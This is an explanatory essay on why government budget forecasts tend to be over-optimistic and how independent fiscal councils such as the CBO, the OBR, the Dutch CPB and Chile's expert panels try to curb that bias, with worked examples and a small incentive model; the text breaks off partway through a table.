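# Independent forecasting institutions as a remedy for optimistic official forecasts

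## Why government forecasts lean optimistic

A fiscal council, or independent fiscal institution, is a public body that produces or assesses budget forecasts and is independent of the sitting government. Two well-known examples are the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Many countries have set up a fiscal council because finance ministries tend to predict faster growth and smaller deficits than actually occur. Forecasts about artificial intelligence pose a related problem because the companies that know most about the next AI systems also have the most at stake in what other people expect of those systems. Budget forecasts have a much longer record, which anyone can compare with what happened.

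Every budget rests on an official forecast, meaning the forecast on which the government bases its plans, whoever produces it. Forecasters start with the economy (growth, unemployment, inflation, interest rates, wages) and work out tax receipts and spending from there. CBO (2025) explained that its economic forecast serves mainly as an input to its ten-year budget projections. Much depends on growth, because tax receipts rise and fall with incomes, sales and profits, while most spending follows from commitments the government has already made. If the economy grows less than forecast, receipts fall short, spending continues largely as planned, and the government borrows the difference.

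Many governments also work under a fiscal rule, a legal or declared limit on the deficit, debt or spending. The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 caps deficits at 3% of GDP and debt at 60%, though debt may exceed the cap if it is falling fast enough. *What should fiscal councils do?* (Calmfors and Wren-Lewis, 2011) sets out the case for such limits. It argues that governments borrow too much and that economists struggle to determine the right level of debt. A simple limit is easy to verify, so voters or fellow member states can punish a government that ignores it. Even so, Calmfors and Wren-Lewis counted 44 breaches of the EU's limits in 177 possible cases before 2008, when there was no worldwide recession to excuse them.

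### Bias and accuracy

The outturn is the value that statisticians later record for whatever the forecaster predicted. The forecast error is the gap between the two. With $F_t$ for the forecast and $A_t$ for the outturn in year $t$:

$$e_t = F_t - A_t$$

A positive error on growth means that the forecaster expected too much of it. A positive error on the budget balance means that the forecaster expected healthier public finances than the country got. Two averages over $n$ forecasts then measure different things:

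$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t \qquad\qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|$$

The mean error measures bias. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an average well away from zero suggests that the forecasts lean in one direction. The mean absolute error measures accuracy by ignoring the sign of each error, so nothing cancels. Many studies instead measure accuracy with the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. CBO (2023) used all of these measures to evaluate its own economic forecasts.

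Four invented growth forecasts, in per cent, show how far apart bias and accuracy can be:

| Year | Forecast | Outturn | Error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

A forecaster who misses growth by 1.5 percentage points in an average year, alternately too high and too low, is unbiased but close to useless when growth averages 2 percent. A second forecaster who predicts half a point too much every year is biased but three times as accurate. The second may still cost a treasury more, because overestimating growth every year pushes borrowing up every year, while the first forecaster's errors raise it in some years and lower it in others.

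Large forecast errors are normal even without bias. CBO (2026) reports that its past projections for the coming budget year had an average absolute error of 6% for revenues and 1.1% of GDP for the deficit.

### From half a point of growth to a deficit

Suppose a country has a GDP of 2,000 billion, and its government collects 40% of GDP in revenue and has fixed its spending in advance. Its finance ministry overestimates growth by 0.5 percentage points a year for three years.

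GDP is about 10 billion below the forecast after one year, 20 billion after two, and 30 billion after three (compounding adds a little). Revenue is 40% of GDP, so it falls short by 4 billion, then 8 billion, then 12 billion. Spending stays as forecast and no taxes are cut, but the deficit in the third year is still 12 billion larger than forecast, or 0.6% of GDP. Over the three years the government borrows an extra 24 billion before interest.

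Assuming fixed spending is a simplification, but a fair one over a year or two, because growth figures arrive late and a government then needs time to design a correction and get it through parliament.

### Frankel's 33 countries

The broadest early evidence on bias in official forecasts comes from *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by the Harvard economist Frankel (2011). He compared governments' own forecasts of growth and the budget balance in 33 countries with the actual results. Twenty-six of the countries are European, because the Stability and Growth Pact requires its members to report such forecasts. The others are Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States.

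| Years ahead | Average over-prediction of growth (points) | Average over-prediction of the budget balance (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Any forecaster's errors get larger further ahead, but an unbiased forecaster's errors should still average close to zero. The average errors in official forecasts instead grow with the horizon, and Frankel suggests this is because genuine uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. American and British forecasters overestimated the budget balance three years ahead by around 3% of GDP. That is roughly the size of the two countries' average deficits, so the forecasters were in effect repeatedly predicting that the deficit would disappear. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, however, were too pessimistic about their budgets on average, and Chile, which leaves key economic estimates to panels of outside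 experts, showed no optimistic bias either.

Frankel also found that growth errors could plausibly explain the budget errors. For each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast, the budget balance was worse than forecast by about half a per cent of GDP, slightly more than the 0.4 per cent in the hypothetical country above.

The bias was larger in booms. Frankel measured how far each country's output was above or below its long-run trend when the government made its forecast. On his estimates, governments over-predicted their budget balance three years out by about 1.4% of GDP when output was at trend, and by about 2.2% when it was 3% above trend. This matters because governments can save most easily in a boom, but a finance minister who expects the boom to last sees no need to. However, the state of the cycle explains only about a tenth of the variation in errors at the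 two- and three-year horizons. Frankel also found extra optimism in slumps, when forecasters expected a quick recovery, but this pattern fits the full sample less well than the one for booms.

How optimistic official forecasts appear depends a good deal on the period studied. For many of the European countries, the three-year-ahead data cover only 2001 to 2009, and a short series that ends in the worst recession in decades will make almost any forecaster look too optimistic. Frankel himself addressed this objection in *Fiscal Pro-cyclicality and Optimistic Forecasts* (2018), where he used private forecasts as a second benchmark.

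### Meeting a limit on paper

Ministers present a budget before the year it covers, so anyone checking it against a fiscal rule has to use a forecast of the deficit. This gives a government bound by such a rule a reason to care about the forecast itself.

Suppose the invented country has a deficit limit of 3% of GDP, and an honest forecast shows a deficit of 3.4% in the third year. The government can find about 8 billion in tax rises or spending cuts, which will be unpopular immediately, or it can add half a point a year to the growth forecast. By the same arithmetic as before, that lowers the forecast deficit to 2.8%, which is within the limit. The shortfall appears three years later, possibly under another government, and ministers can blame bad luck. Nobody can prove them wrong because, as Frankel pointed out, nobody can prove what the unbiased growth forecast would have been.

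If governments adjust forecasts to meet budget targets, their forecasts should be more optimistic where a budget rule applies. Frankel tested this by comparing countries subject to the Stability and Growth Pact with the rest. Two years ahead, the countries under the pact over-predicted their budget balances by an additional 0.9% of GDP. At one and three years, the difference had the same sign but was not statistically significant. The extra optimism came mostly in booms. Two and three years ahead, it grew by about half a per cent of GDP for every 1% that output stood above trend. Frankel concluded that political leaders were meeting their targets by adjusting forecasts when they should have adjusted policy. His later work with Jesse Schreger added to the suspicion. They found that euro-area governments never forecast a deficit above 3% of GDP for the following year, while private forecasters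 did.

Countries overestimated their growth in the five years before they joined the euro, but Frankel found no optimism in their budget forecasts. He suggested that admission depended on the deficit a country actually reported, so an optimistic forecast would not have helped it join. Governments can also have an incentive to be pessimistic. Canada over-predicted its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because its government had promised a balanced budget and wanted a margin of safety.

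### What the averages cannot tell apart

A government that shades its forecasts would produce a positive mean error, but there are also more innocent explanations. Forecasters may have missed a slowdown that everybody else missed too, or ministers may sincerely overrate their own policies. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis thought that politicians overestimate their influence on growth and may press civil servants for hopeful numbers, and they accepted that voters can share the optimism. Frankel suggested that some official deficit forecasts may really be targets. In those cases, the finance ministry writes down the balance it hopes to achieve, spending departments spend more than planned, and the gap enters the data as a forecast error.

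Each of these, or any mixture of them, could produce an average over-prediction of 1.5% of GDP, so the size of the average doesn't help distinguish them. Comparing countries with and without a rule is more informative, because honest error has no obvious reason to grow when a deficit limit applies. The comparison still falls short of proof, because the euro countries also shared a currency and a central bank, and several of them had the same kind of boom.

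Single cases are even weaker evidence. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of roughly 4% a year from 2025 to 2028. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington budget watchdog, puts actual growth at about 2.5% in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2% in 2026 in its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. The committee warns against judging the projection by such a gap, since other laws and economic events also affected growth.

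### Jonung and Larch's independent forecaster

Several years before Frankel's study, Jonung and Larch (2004), two economists at the European Commission, argued in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* that the remedy was to take the forecast away from the finance ministry. They compared one-year-ahead official growth forecasts with actual growth in the EU's four largest economies from 1987 to 2004. They did the same for three smaller countries where an independent agency already produced the official growth forecast, over periods ending in 2003.

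| Country | Who made the forecast | Mean error (points) | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Government | 0.61 | 1.91 |
| France | Government | 0.42 | 1.45 |
| Italy | Government | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| United Kingdom | Government | −0.04 | 1.29 |
| Belgium | Independent agency | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| Netherlands | Independent agency | −0.18 | 1.41 |
| Austria | Independent agency | −0.10 | 1.24 |

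Jonung and Larch found a statistically significant bias in Germany, France and Italy and none in the other four. The British Treasury is a real example of the invented forecaster with no bias, and its typical miss was nearly as large as Italy's. Its record also shows that a finance ministry can produce unbiased growth forecasts one year ahead without outside help, although Frankel's figures for British budget forecasts three years ahead are far worse. The independent agencies' typical misses were about as large as those of the French, Italian and British governments. The agencies differed from France and Italy in having no clear lean, though for Belgium that finding rests on a short run of data and an average error not far below France's.

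They also argued that the bias does damage. They estimated that it had added about one percentage point of GDP to German and Italian debt in the first five years of the monetary union, and half a point to French debt. In a regression that pooled the four large countries, over-predicting underlying growth was associated with a weaker budget balance, even after they removed the effects of boom and slump. When they examined each country separately, the link was clear in Germany and France, weak in Italy and absent in the United Kingdom. Martin (2013), a discussant of the paper, wrote in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* that the evidence of bias was persuasive but the evidence on its effects was less so, and asked why the sample had only four countries.

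Jonung and Larch's working hypothesis was that governments favour optimistic forecasts because these make them look successful and let them put off unpopular measures. The journal version, *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (2006), suggested only that the bias may be politically motivated. In the later *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, Larch, Malzubris and Busse wrote more directly that some EU governments had used optimism about medium-term growth to postpone fiscal adjustment or justify expansions.

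Jonung and Larch's proposal borrowed from central banking. A forecasting authority, with legal protection from political pressure and a head chosen on merit, would publish forecasts of growth and the other variables that drive the budget. The law would require the finance ministry to use these forecasts and no others. Ministers would still make every decision about taxes and spending, but they would have to take responsibility for the size of the deficit they chose. Jonung and Larch thought the authority would be easy to hold to account, since anyone could check its record after, say, five years, and they suggested cutting the head's pay for large or systematic errors.

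Five years is too short to distinguish bias from luck. The agencies in the paper's table typically missed by about 1.3 points, so the average error over five annual forecasts will stray from zero by around 0.6 points through luck alone, which is as large as the whole bias the paper found in Germany.

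## What makes a forecasting body independent

Counting the ways a government could get the forecast it wants is a more useful test of a forecaster's independence than looking at its legal protection or its record. The legal protection that Jonung and Larch proposed would not be enough, because a government could still influence the forecast through, for instance, the forecaster's budget or its access to tax data. A forecaster's record doesn't show whether it is independent either. The British Treasury produced unbiased one-year growth forecasts under a minister, and a forecaster free from ministerial control may still be wrong for years.

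### Six things to check

The finance minister in the earlier example needs an extra half a point of growth to get under a deficit limit. Suppose a separate office now produces the official forecast and refuses to add it. The minister could respond in several ways, and each suggests something an outsider can look up.

- The minister could replace the head of the office, or hint that a second term depends on cooperation. So check who appoints and dismisses the leaders, for how long, and on what grounds.
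- The minister could cut the office's money. So check who sets the budget and how far ahead.
- The minister could promote helpful analysts and move awkward ones. So check who employs the staff.
- The minister could hold back the latest tax receipts. So check whether the office has a legal right to government information.
- The minister could prescribe a model that gives higher growth. So check who chooses the methods and makes the final judgement.
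- The minister could sit on the result until after the budget. So check whether the office can publish without permission.

Strength in one aspect of independence doesn't make up for weakness in another. An office whose head is protected from dismissal will still rely on the ministry's figures if it has no data of its own.

The six checks do not cover whether the government has to use the forecast, so ministers may ignore an office that passes all of them.

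### CBO and the OBR in law

Congress created CBO in 1974 to get budget information that did not come from the president's staff. CBO's founding provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Establishment* section. The OBR began work in 2010, a year before the UK Parliament's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gave it a statutory basis.

| | CBO | OBR |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint the director for four years. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution. | The chancellor (the finance minister) appoints the chair and two colleagues for five years. The House of Commons Treasury Committee must consent to each appointment and dismissal. |
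| Budget | Congress votes the money. | The Treasury decides the amount. |
| Staff | The director hires them and sets their pay. | The OBR hires them as civil servants, on terms a minister approves. |
| Information | Federal agencies must supply any available material the director considers necessary. | The OBR has a right to any information held by ministers or departments that it reasonably needs. |
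| Methods | CBO chooses them, but must take most tax estimates from a congressional committee. | The OBR chooses them. The Treasury may give guidance on timing but not on methods. |
| Publication | CBO releases all its cost estimates and analytic reports. | The OBR must publish its reports and lay them before Parliament. |

Congress, not the president, chooses, pays and can dismiss CBO's director, and it also sets the agency's priorities (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). CBO is therefore independent of the executive but not of the legislature. The law requires two congressional leaders to appoint the director without regard to political affiliation, but it lists no grounds for removal, so a majority in one chamber could dismiss a director over an unwelcome estimate. The Senate's original bill included a six-year term and a vote of approval in both chambers, according to Budget Counsel's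 reference on the 1974 Act, *CBA, as Enacted (Contents)*, but the current law has neither.

CBO's director has less security than the OBR's chair, at least on paper. The chancellor can dismiss an OBR member only for a listed reason, such as long absence, bankruptcy, misconduct or inability to do the job. The chair and two colleagues form the Budget Responsibility Committee, which makes the forecasts, and dismissing any of them also requires the Treasury Committee's consent. Dismissing the non-executive members, who review the OBR's work, does not require that consent. The OBR nominates them and the chancellor appoints them, and members of Parliament have no veto. The Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* explainer notes that the Treasury Committee has no such power over any appointments other than those to the Budget Responsibility Committee.

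Congress strengthened CBO's right to information in September 2024. Until then, an agency could refuse to provide material if disclosing it would break the law. Congress removed that exception and required CBO to keep the material as confidential as the agency had to. A later law can narrow CBO's right only if it names the provision. The OBR's right, in section 9 of its Act, still does not override other laws that restrict disclosure. It covers only information that ministers and departments hold, so the OBR cannot require a bank or an oil company to provide information under it.

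CBO must also let the public copy the data it obtains from agencies, with some exceptions, under the U.S. Code's *Public access to budget data* (2024) provision. Outsiders can then check a forecast against its inputs, which makes it harder for Congress or CBO itself to skew the numbers unnoticed.

Neither CBO nor the OBR is wholly free in its methods. CBO's baseline forecast generally assumes that current law continues, partly because Congress has written rules for constructing it. The OBR has "complete discretion" over how it does its main job, but it may not examine what would happen under policies other than the government's. Both therefore produce conditional forecasts, which describe what will happen if stated assumptions hold.

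The OBR and CBO differ most in the status of their forecasts. The OBR's is the British government's official forecast, and the Treasury does not produce a rival one. In the US, CBO and the president's Office of Management and Budget each produce a forecast. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told British MPs that neither is really the official one (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). CBO's cost estimates are also advisory, and Congress's budget committees decide whether to use them to enforce budget rules.

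The OBR's official status depends on the government's stated intention to adopt its forecasts. That intention is set out in the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the Treasury writes and the House of Commons approves. The Institute for Government points out that a chancellor may still choose other assumptions. Until the UK Parliament amended the 2011 Act in 2024, a chancellor could also announce large tax cuts without requesting a forecast, as happened in September 2022. The Treasury must now request one before ministers announce any fiscally significant measure, except a temporary response to an emergency. If the Treasury fails to do so, the OBR must alert the Treasury Committee and publish its own costing.

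### The Dutch and Belgian bureaus

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the government's official budget forecasts. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) names only two other national bodies that do this for their governments, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) and Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau. Both supplied figures for Jonung and Larch's table of independent growth forecasters.

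The committee's description overstates the CPB's role. Laura van Geest, who used to run the CPB, told the same committee that the Dutch government must use the CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates but may then make its own budget forecast. The CPB also publishes a budget forecast, and she said the two usually differ only slightly. A third body, the Council of State, judges whether the government is keeping to its fiscal rules. In Britain, the OBR forecasts both the economy and the budget and judges whether the government is keeping to its fiscal rules, but it does not make policy.

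Under the Dutch split, the finance ministry can still be optimistic about how much tax a given amount of growth will bring in. But it would then have to explain why it forecast a smaller deficit than the CPB when both had used the same economic forecast. Van Geest also thought the split made her job easier. In Britain, by contrast, newspapers tend to blame the OBR when a chancellor runs short of headroom, the margin by which a forecast shows the government meeting its fiscal rule, because the OBR produces that figure.

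The CPB would score poorly on the checklist if judged only on its legal status. It is formally part of the economics ministry, whose minister appoints its director. Government instructions from 2012 bar ministers from steering its methods or findings, but a cabinet can rewrite instructions more easily than a statute. Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau has a little more distance from ministers, as a separate public agency that answers to the prime minister and the economy minister. Under a 1994 law, it prepares the economic forecast that the federal government uses to draw up its budget. In both countries, officials elsewhere in government produce much of the budget forecast itself.

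### Independence in practice

The CPB's reputation for independence rests mostly on custom. It was founded in 1945, and Dutch parties of the left and right voluntarily send it their election manifestos for costing, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it worked for the minister. A statute can't create that kind of trust, although a custom is easier to abandon than a legal requirement.

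The OBR has strong legal protection but depends a good deal on the Treasury, the ministry it is meant to be independent of, for its everyday work. According to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the Treasury supplies its IT network, payroll, accounting and human resources services, the two organisations jointly own the main economic model, and the chancellor commissions each forecast with at least ten weeks' notice. Outsiders got early access to the November 2025 forecast, an error that led the OBR's chair to resign. The OBR has since stopped using its own website for its most sensitive documents, and the Treasury put the March 2026 forecast online on its behalf.

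None of this proves interference. The body had only 55 staff in March 2026, so running its own payroll would waste money, and two sides that share a model can still make different judgements about productivity. But sharing a model makes it harder to notice a mistake that both sides have built into it.

The OBR's budget is the clearest case of a protection that exists in practice but not in law. The 2011 Act lets the Treasury pay the OBR whatever it considers appropriate, on whatever conditions it likes. The Treasury has fixed the amount at about £6.4 million a year until 2027-28. This partly meets a recommendation from van Geest's external review of the OBR that funding should be settled at least three years ahead. A chancellor who wanted to punish the OBR by cutting its budget before then could not do so quietly. However, the sum is flat in cash terms, so inflation reduces its real value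 every year.

Parliament's veto over appointments is also limited, because the Treasury Committee can reject a candidate but cannot make the Treasury propose one. After the OBR's chair resigned in December 2025, the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, and the OBR's two remaining committee members ran it in the meantime.

Pressure is difficult to observe. The OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers, and its leaders state that nobody in government has pressed them to change a conclusion. That statement has some value, since a false one would be risky with so many officials involved in each forecast. But a forecaster could still soften a judgement in advance to avoid an argument. People who deal with the OBR privately told Van Geest's reviewers that it was independent and impartial. Their views are better evidence than the OBR's own assurance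 because they have less reason to defend it, but they are still evidence about its reputation.

### Independence and expertise

Expertise is distinct from independence, and the laws treat the two separately. The chancellor may appoint someone to the OBR's forecasting committee only if that person has relevant knowledge or experience, a requirement unrelated to who can dismiss them. Before 2010, the Treasury had many skilled forecasters, but they were not independent of the chancellor, who signed off their work. A panel of randomly chosen citizens would be independent but would not know how to forecast corporation tax.

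In a small field, expertise and independence can conflict. People who understand a government's finances in detail have usually learned about them inside the government. Tom Josephs, one of the OBR's three current committee members, spent ten years at the Treasury, helped set up the OBR as its first chief of staff, and later returned to the Treasury to run its work on fiscal policy. The previous chair had also been the Treasury's director of fiscal policy. Such careers give forecasters the knowledge to spot a doubtful costing, but may also lead them to share the Treasury's assumptions without any pressure, which rules on dismissal can't prevent.

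Staff size also affects independence. CBO has about 270 staff, nearly five times as many as the OBR, and can do much of its analysis itself. The OBR relies on specialists in the tax and welfare departments for the detail of its budget forecast, then scrutinises and adjusts what they send. This reliance makes its right to information and explanations more important, but that right is useful only if OBR staff can tell when an explanation is poor.

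### The audited Treasury forecasts

Governments have also tried to take only part of the forecast away from the finance ministry. In 1997, Britain's new chancellor, Gordon Brown, invited the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, to examine key assumptions behind the Treasury's forecasts. Parliament put the arrangement into law in the Finance Act 1998.

The auditor was about as independent as a British public official can be. The head of the office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons. Under the present law, the Comptroller serves for ten years and can be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. The office hired its own staff and reported to Parliament. But the Treasury chose which assumptions to submit, and the auditor judged whether they were reasonable. Treasury officials still made the forecast, and the chancellor approved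 it. Of the six checks, the audit office passed those on leadership, money, staff and publication, but it had no control over the forecasting methods and could not look for problems outside the assumptions it received.

An audit that checks whether each assumption is reasonable can still miss a large bias in the overall forecast. Suppose a deficit forecast depends on five assumptions, and varying each across its plausible range changes the deficit by 0.4% of GDP. If a ministry picks the favourable end each time, each choice lowers the forecast deficit by 0.2% of GDP compared with the midpoint. An auditor can honestly pass all five assumptions as reasonable, even though together they make the forecast deficit 1% of GDP too small.

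The audited forecasts have a poor record, as far as it can be separated from that of the surrounding years. The Institute for Government calls the Treasury's pre-2010 forecasts consistently over-optimistic, and says the OBR's errors have been smaller on average than the Treasury's were in the previous decade, when the audits were running. Frankel found large errors in British budget forecasts three years ahead, and these also come partly from the audited years. By contrast, British growth forecasts are unbiased in Jonung and Larch's data, although more than half of their period came before the first audit. These findings are compatible if the optimism was in longer-range forecasts, or in how tax receipts were forecast from growth.

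This record shows that final forecasts can have large, one-sided errors even when an independent body checks selected assumptions. The audits may still have had some effect. The decade ended in a financial crisis that hardly any forecaster predicted, and nobody knows what the forecasts would have looked like without the audits.

The National Audit Office's *Examination of the forecasts prepared by the interim Office for Budget Responsibility* (June 2010) was the last audit in the series, and it was unusual because it covered the forecasts of a newly created body. The 2011 Act then repealed the audit provisions. Once Parliament had moved the whole forecast out of the Treasury, it no longer wanted an outside auditor to approve parts of it.

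### Canada's averages

Since the mid-1990s Canada's finance department has surveyed private-sector economists and based its budgets on the average of their forecasts for growth, interest rates and similar variables. The minister does not appoint the economists, pay their salaries or choose their models, and most of them publish their forecasts anyway. The economic part of Canada's forecast therefore meets much of the checklist without a new institution.

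Averaging also improves accuracy, within limits. Write each economist's error as a shared part $c$ and a personal part $u_i$. The error of the average over $n$ economists is then

$$\bar{e} = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

When the department asks more economists, their individual errors tend to cancel in the average forecast, but the errors they share remain. If all of them fail to predict a recession, the average forecast will also miss it.

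The arrangement gives forecasters no right to government information and makes nobody responsible for the result. A bank economist answers to the bank and doesn't have to explain a wrong forecast to Parliament. Most importantly, the survey covers the economy but not the budget. The finance department itself turns the average forecast into revenue and spending figures, and in the early years it also added safety margins. This fits the pessimism Frankel found in Canada's budget forecasts. Although the government did not set the growth forecast, it could still shift the budget forecast in the direction it preferred, which at that time was towards caution.

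### Chile's panels

Chile's experts have a narrower task but more influence over the outcome. Its fiscal rule, introduced in the early 2000s, ties spending to the revenue the government would collect if the economy were at its trend level and copper, the main export, were at its long-run price. Someone has to estimate both the trend and the long-run price. If copper sells at 4 dollars a pound and the long-run price is 3, the government must save the revenue from the extra dollar. A minister who could set the long-run price at 4 dollars would be able to spend that revenue instead.

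The finance ministry asks two panels of outside experts for estimates. One panel estimates the long-run copper price, and the ministry drops the highest and lowest figures and averages the rest. The other estimates the inputs for trend output, such as the future growth of the labour force and of productivity, and the ministry puts them into a standard formula. A minister who wanted a higher number would have to persuade several people with jobs elsewhere, and a single extreme estimate of the copper price would be dropped.

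Chile's experts make independent judgements on the two numbers where over-optimism would do the most damage, but they meet few of the other criteria on the checklist. In the original design, the ministry convened the panels, set the questions and did the calculations, and the panels had no staff or budget to examine the rest of the forecast. A legally autonomous fiscal council has overseen the process only since 2019.

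Frankel credited the panels for Chile's good record, and their design gives good reason to believe him. But copper prices rose far more in the mid-2000s than experts had expected. Forecasters who missed that boom would have looked prudent under any arrangement, so Chile's record in those years is weaker evidence for the panels than it first appears.

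## How an independent body could reduce bias

A forecaster who doesn't answer to the finance minister has little reason to inflate the growth forecast. But an honest forecast improves the budget only if it changes the numbers the government uses. An independent body can produce the official forecast, vet the government's forecast, publish a competing one, or measure the errors in past forecasts. Each approach works only under certain conditions, and many countries combine them.

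### Delegation

Under delegation, the independent body produces the official forecast, as the OBR does in Britain. The minister in the earlier example can no longer add half a point a year to the growth forecast, and must either find the 8 billion in tax rises and spending cuts or openly break the deficit limit. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis thought delegating only the forecast would be the right remedy where over-optimism about growth is the cause of excessive borrowing.

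An independent body can reduce bias only if the government is required to use its forecasts and those forecasts cover all the numbers that ministers would otherwise skew, including tax receipts and growth.

Delegation also has drawbacks. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis warned that forecasting takes a lot of staff and may crowd out a council's other work. Forecasts are usually wrong, sometimes by a lot, and a large error could weaken the council's authority when it criticises the government on other matters. Producing the official forecast also requires constant contact with the finance ministry, which could compromise the council's independence.

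In five EU countries (Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia), a long-established institute makes the economic forecast and a second body monitors the fiscal rules, according to the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025). The Commission warns that this split may leave the public unsure which of the two is the national watchdog.

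### Endorsement

Under endorsement, the finance ministry still produces the forecasts, but an independent body must formally approve them. EU Regulation 473/2013, adopted in May 2013, requires euro-area countries to base their annual budgets and medium-term plans on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Ireland chose endorsement and left forecasting to its Department of Finance, as the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *The Endorsement Function and the Memorandum of Understanding* (2013) explains.

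In principle, the ministry sends the council a draft forecast, the council compares it with its own view of the economy, and the ministry revises any number the council won't accept. The council's power comes from the embarrassment a public refusal would cause just before a budget. It therefore has to be willing to refuse, and it needs the time and staff to form its own view. In Bulgaria, a new euro member, a bill that parliament passed at first reading in autumn 2026 would give the fiscal council only five working days to approve the finance minister's forecast, according to Fakti.bg's *Parliament approves amendments to the Fiscal Council Act at first reading*. A council could hardly build a forecast in that time, so it would need one ready before the minister's arrived.

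Even a diligent council will accept a range of forecasts, because nobody knows what growth will be. Suppose it endorses anything within 0.3 points of its own estimate. The minister who wanted to add half a point a year to the growth forecast can still add 0.3, which lowers the forecast deficit in the third year from 3.4% of GDP to just over the 3% limit. The minister must now make some real savings, but far less than 8 billion.

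In 2024, the EU extended a weaker form of its requirements to countries outside the euro. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265* (2024) requires every member state to have a fiscal council that produces, assesses or endorses the economic forecast. A council that only assesses a forecast can criticise it but cannot withhold approval. An earlier draft, which EU Monitor reproduces, allowed only production or endorsement and also covered budget forecasts. The directive leaves the stricter 2013 regulation in place for euro countries, but the EU has since been revising it. Member states' ambassadors were due to confirm a compromise text of the Council of the EU's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) No 1173/2011 and (EU) No 473/2013* (2026) in June 2026.

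Practice is looser than the 2013 rule suggests. In the European Commission's 2025 count, five councils produced the economic forecast and 14 endorsed it. The councils in Finland and France only assessed it, even though both countries use the euro. Only about half of the EU's councils endorsed or assessed the budget forecast before parliament adopted the budget.

### A rival forecast

A council with no power over the official forecast can still publish its own. If the government forecasts 2% growth and the council forecasts 1.5%, opposition politicians and journalists can ask about the difference. Ministers will then have to defend their forecast, though the gap doesn't prove that they made it too optimistic on purpose.

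The comparison is fair only if both forecasts assume the same policies and use data from about the same date. For the comparison to matter, people also have to notice the rival forecast and trust it more than the government's. Banks and research institutes already publish forecasts, but Calmfors and Wren-Lewis gave three reasons for a public body to do so too. First, official status attracts media attention, and a government finds it harder to ignore a body it set up itself. Second, an official council can have a formal place in the budget process, such as hearings in parliament. Third, a council gives academics a reason to work on fiscal policy year after year, which their careers otherwise discourage. They added that a council's long-run influence would still depend mainly on its reputation for impartial and competent analysis.

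EU law requires some of these comparisons. Goretti (2015), in *Endorsement of macroeconomic forecasts*, noted that countries had to compare their economic forecasts with the European Commission's under an earlier directive. Under the Council of the EU's 2024 directive, they must also explain significant differences. If a government rejects its fiscal council's assessment, it must publish its reasons within two months ("comply or explain"). By then the budget debate may have moved on to other issues. The European Commission found that such a duty doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer, while governments in Denmark and the Netherlands customarily respond to their councils without being required to.

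### Regular evaluation

An evaluator publishes the forecaster's average error once the outcomes are known. A minister who expects this has less to gain from optimism, since the shortfall will eventually be attributed to the minister. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis thought that the risk of later criticism from an official watchdog would make a government more disciplined in advance.

Under the Council of the EU's directive, an independent body other than the forecaster must regularly evaluate official forecasts and publish the results. If it finds a significant bias in the economic forecasts over at least four consecutive years, the government must take "the necessary action" and make that action public. The directive doesn't define a significant bias or specify the action.

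Four years of forecasts are too few to tell bias from luck, and so are the five years that Jonung and Larch suggested. If errors in either direction are equally likely and independent from year to year, an unbiased forecaster has a 1 in 16 chance of over-predicting growth four years in a row.

Evaluating past forecasts can reduce bias only if a finding of bias hurts someone who can change future forecasts. The finance minister may have left office before four years of outturns are available, so evaluation relies on a party or ministry caring about its reputation beyond a minister's term.

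### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers shows how exposure limits optimism. A government over-predicts growth by $b$ percentage points. Each point is worth $a$ to it, because optimism lets it put off unpopular measures. With probability $p$, somebody exposes the bias and the government pays $cb^2/2$, so a large exaggeration costs proportionately more than a small one. Its expected payoff is

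$$U(b) = ab - \frac{p\,c\,b^2}{2}$$

A little more optimism brings an extra gain of $a$ and an extra expected cost of $pcb$. The government keeps adding optimism until the two are equal, which happens at

$$b^* = \frac{a}{p\,c}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the government over-predicts growth by 0.5 points when the chance of exposure is 0.2. If a fiscal council raises that chance to 0.8, the bias falls to 0.125 points.

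A rival forecast or a regular evaluation reduces bias by raising $p$. Endorsement caps $b$, and delegation takes the choice of $b$ away from the government.

A council can expose every exaggeration and still change nothing if voters don't care, which in the model means a low $c$. The model also assumes the council is unbiased. Suppose instead that the council over-predicts growth by $k$ and measures the government's optimism against its own forecast. The government's penalty then depends on the distance between $b$ and $k$, so it chooses $b^* = k + a/(pc)$.

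| Situation | $p$ | $c$ | $k$ | Government's bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak scrutiny | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
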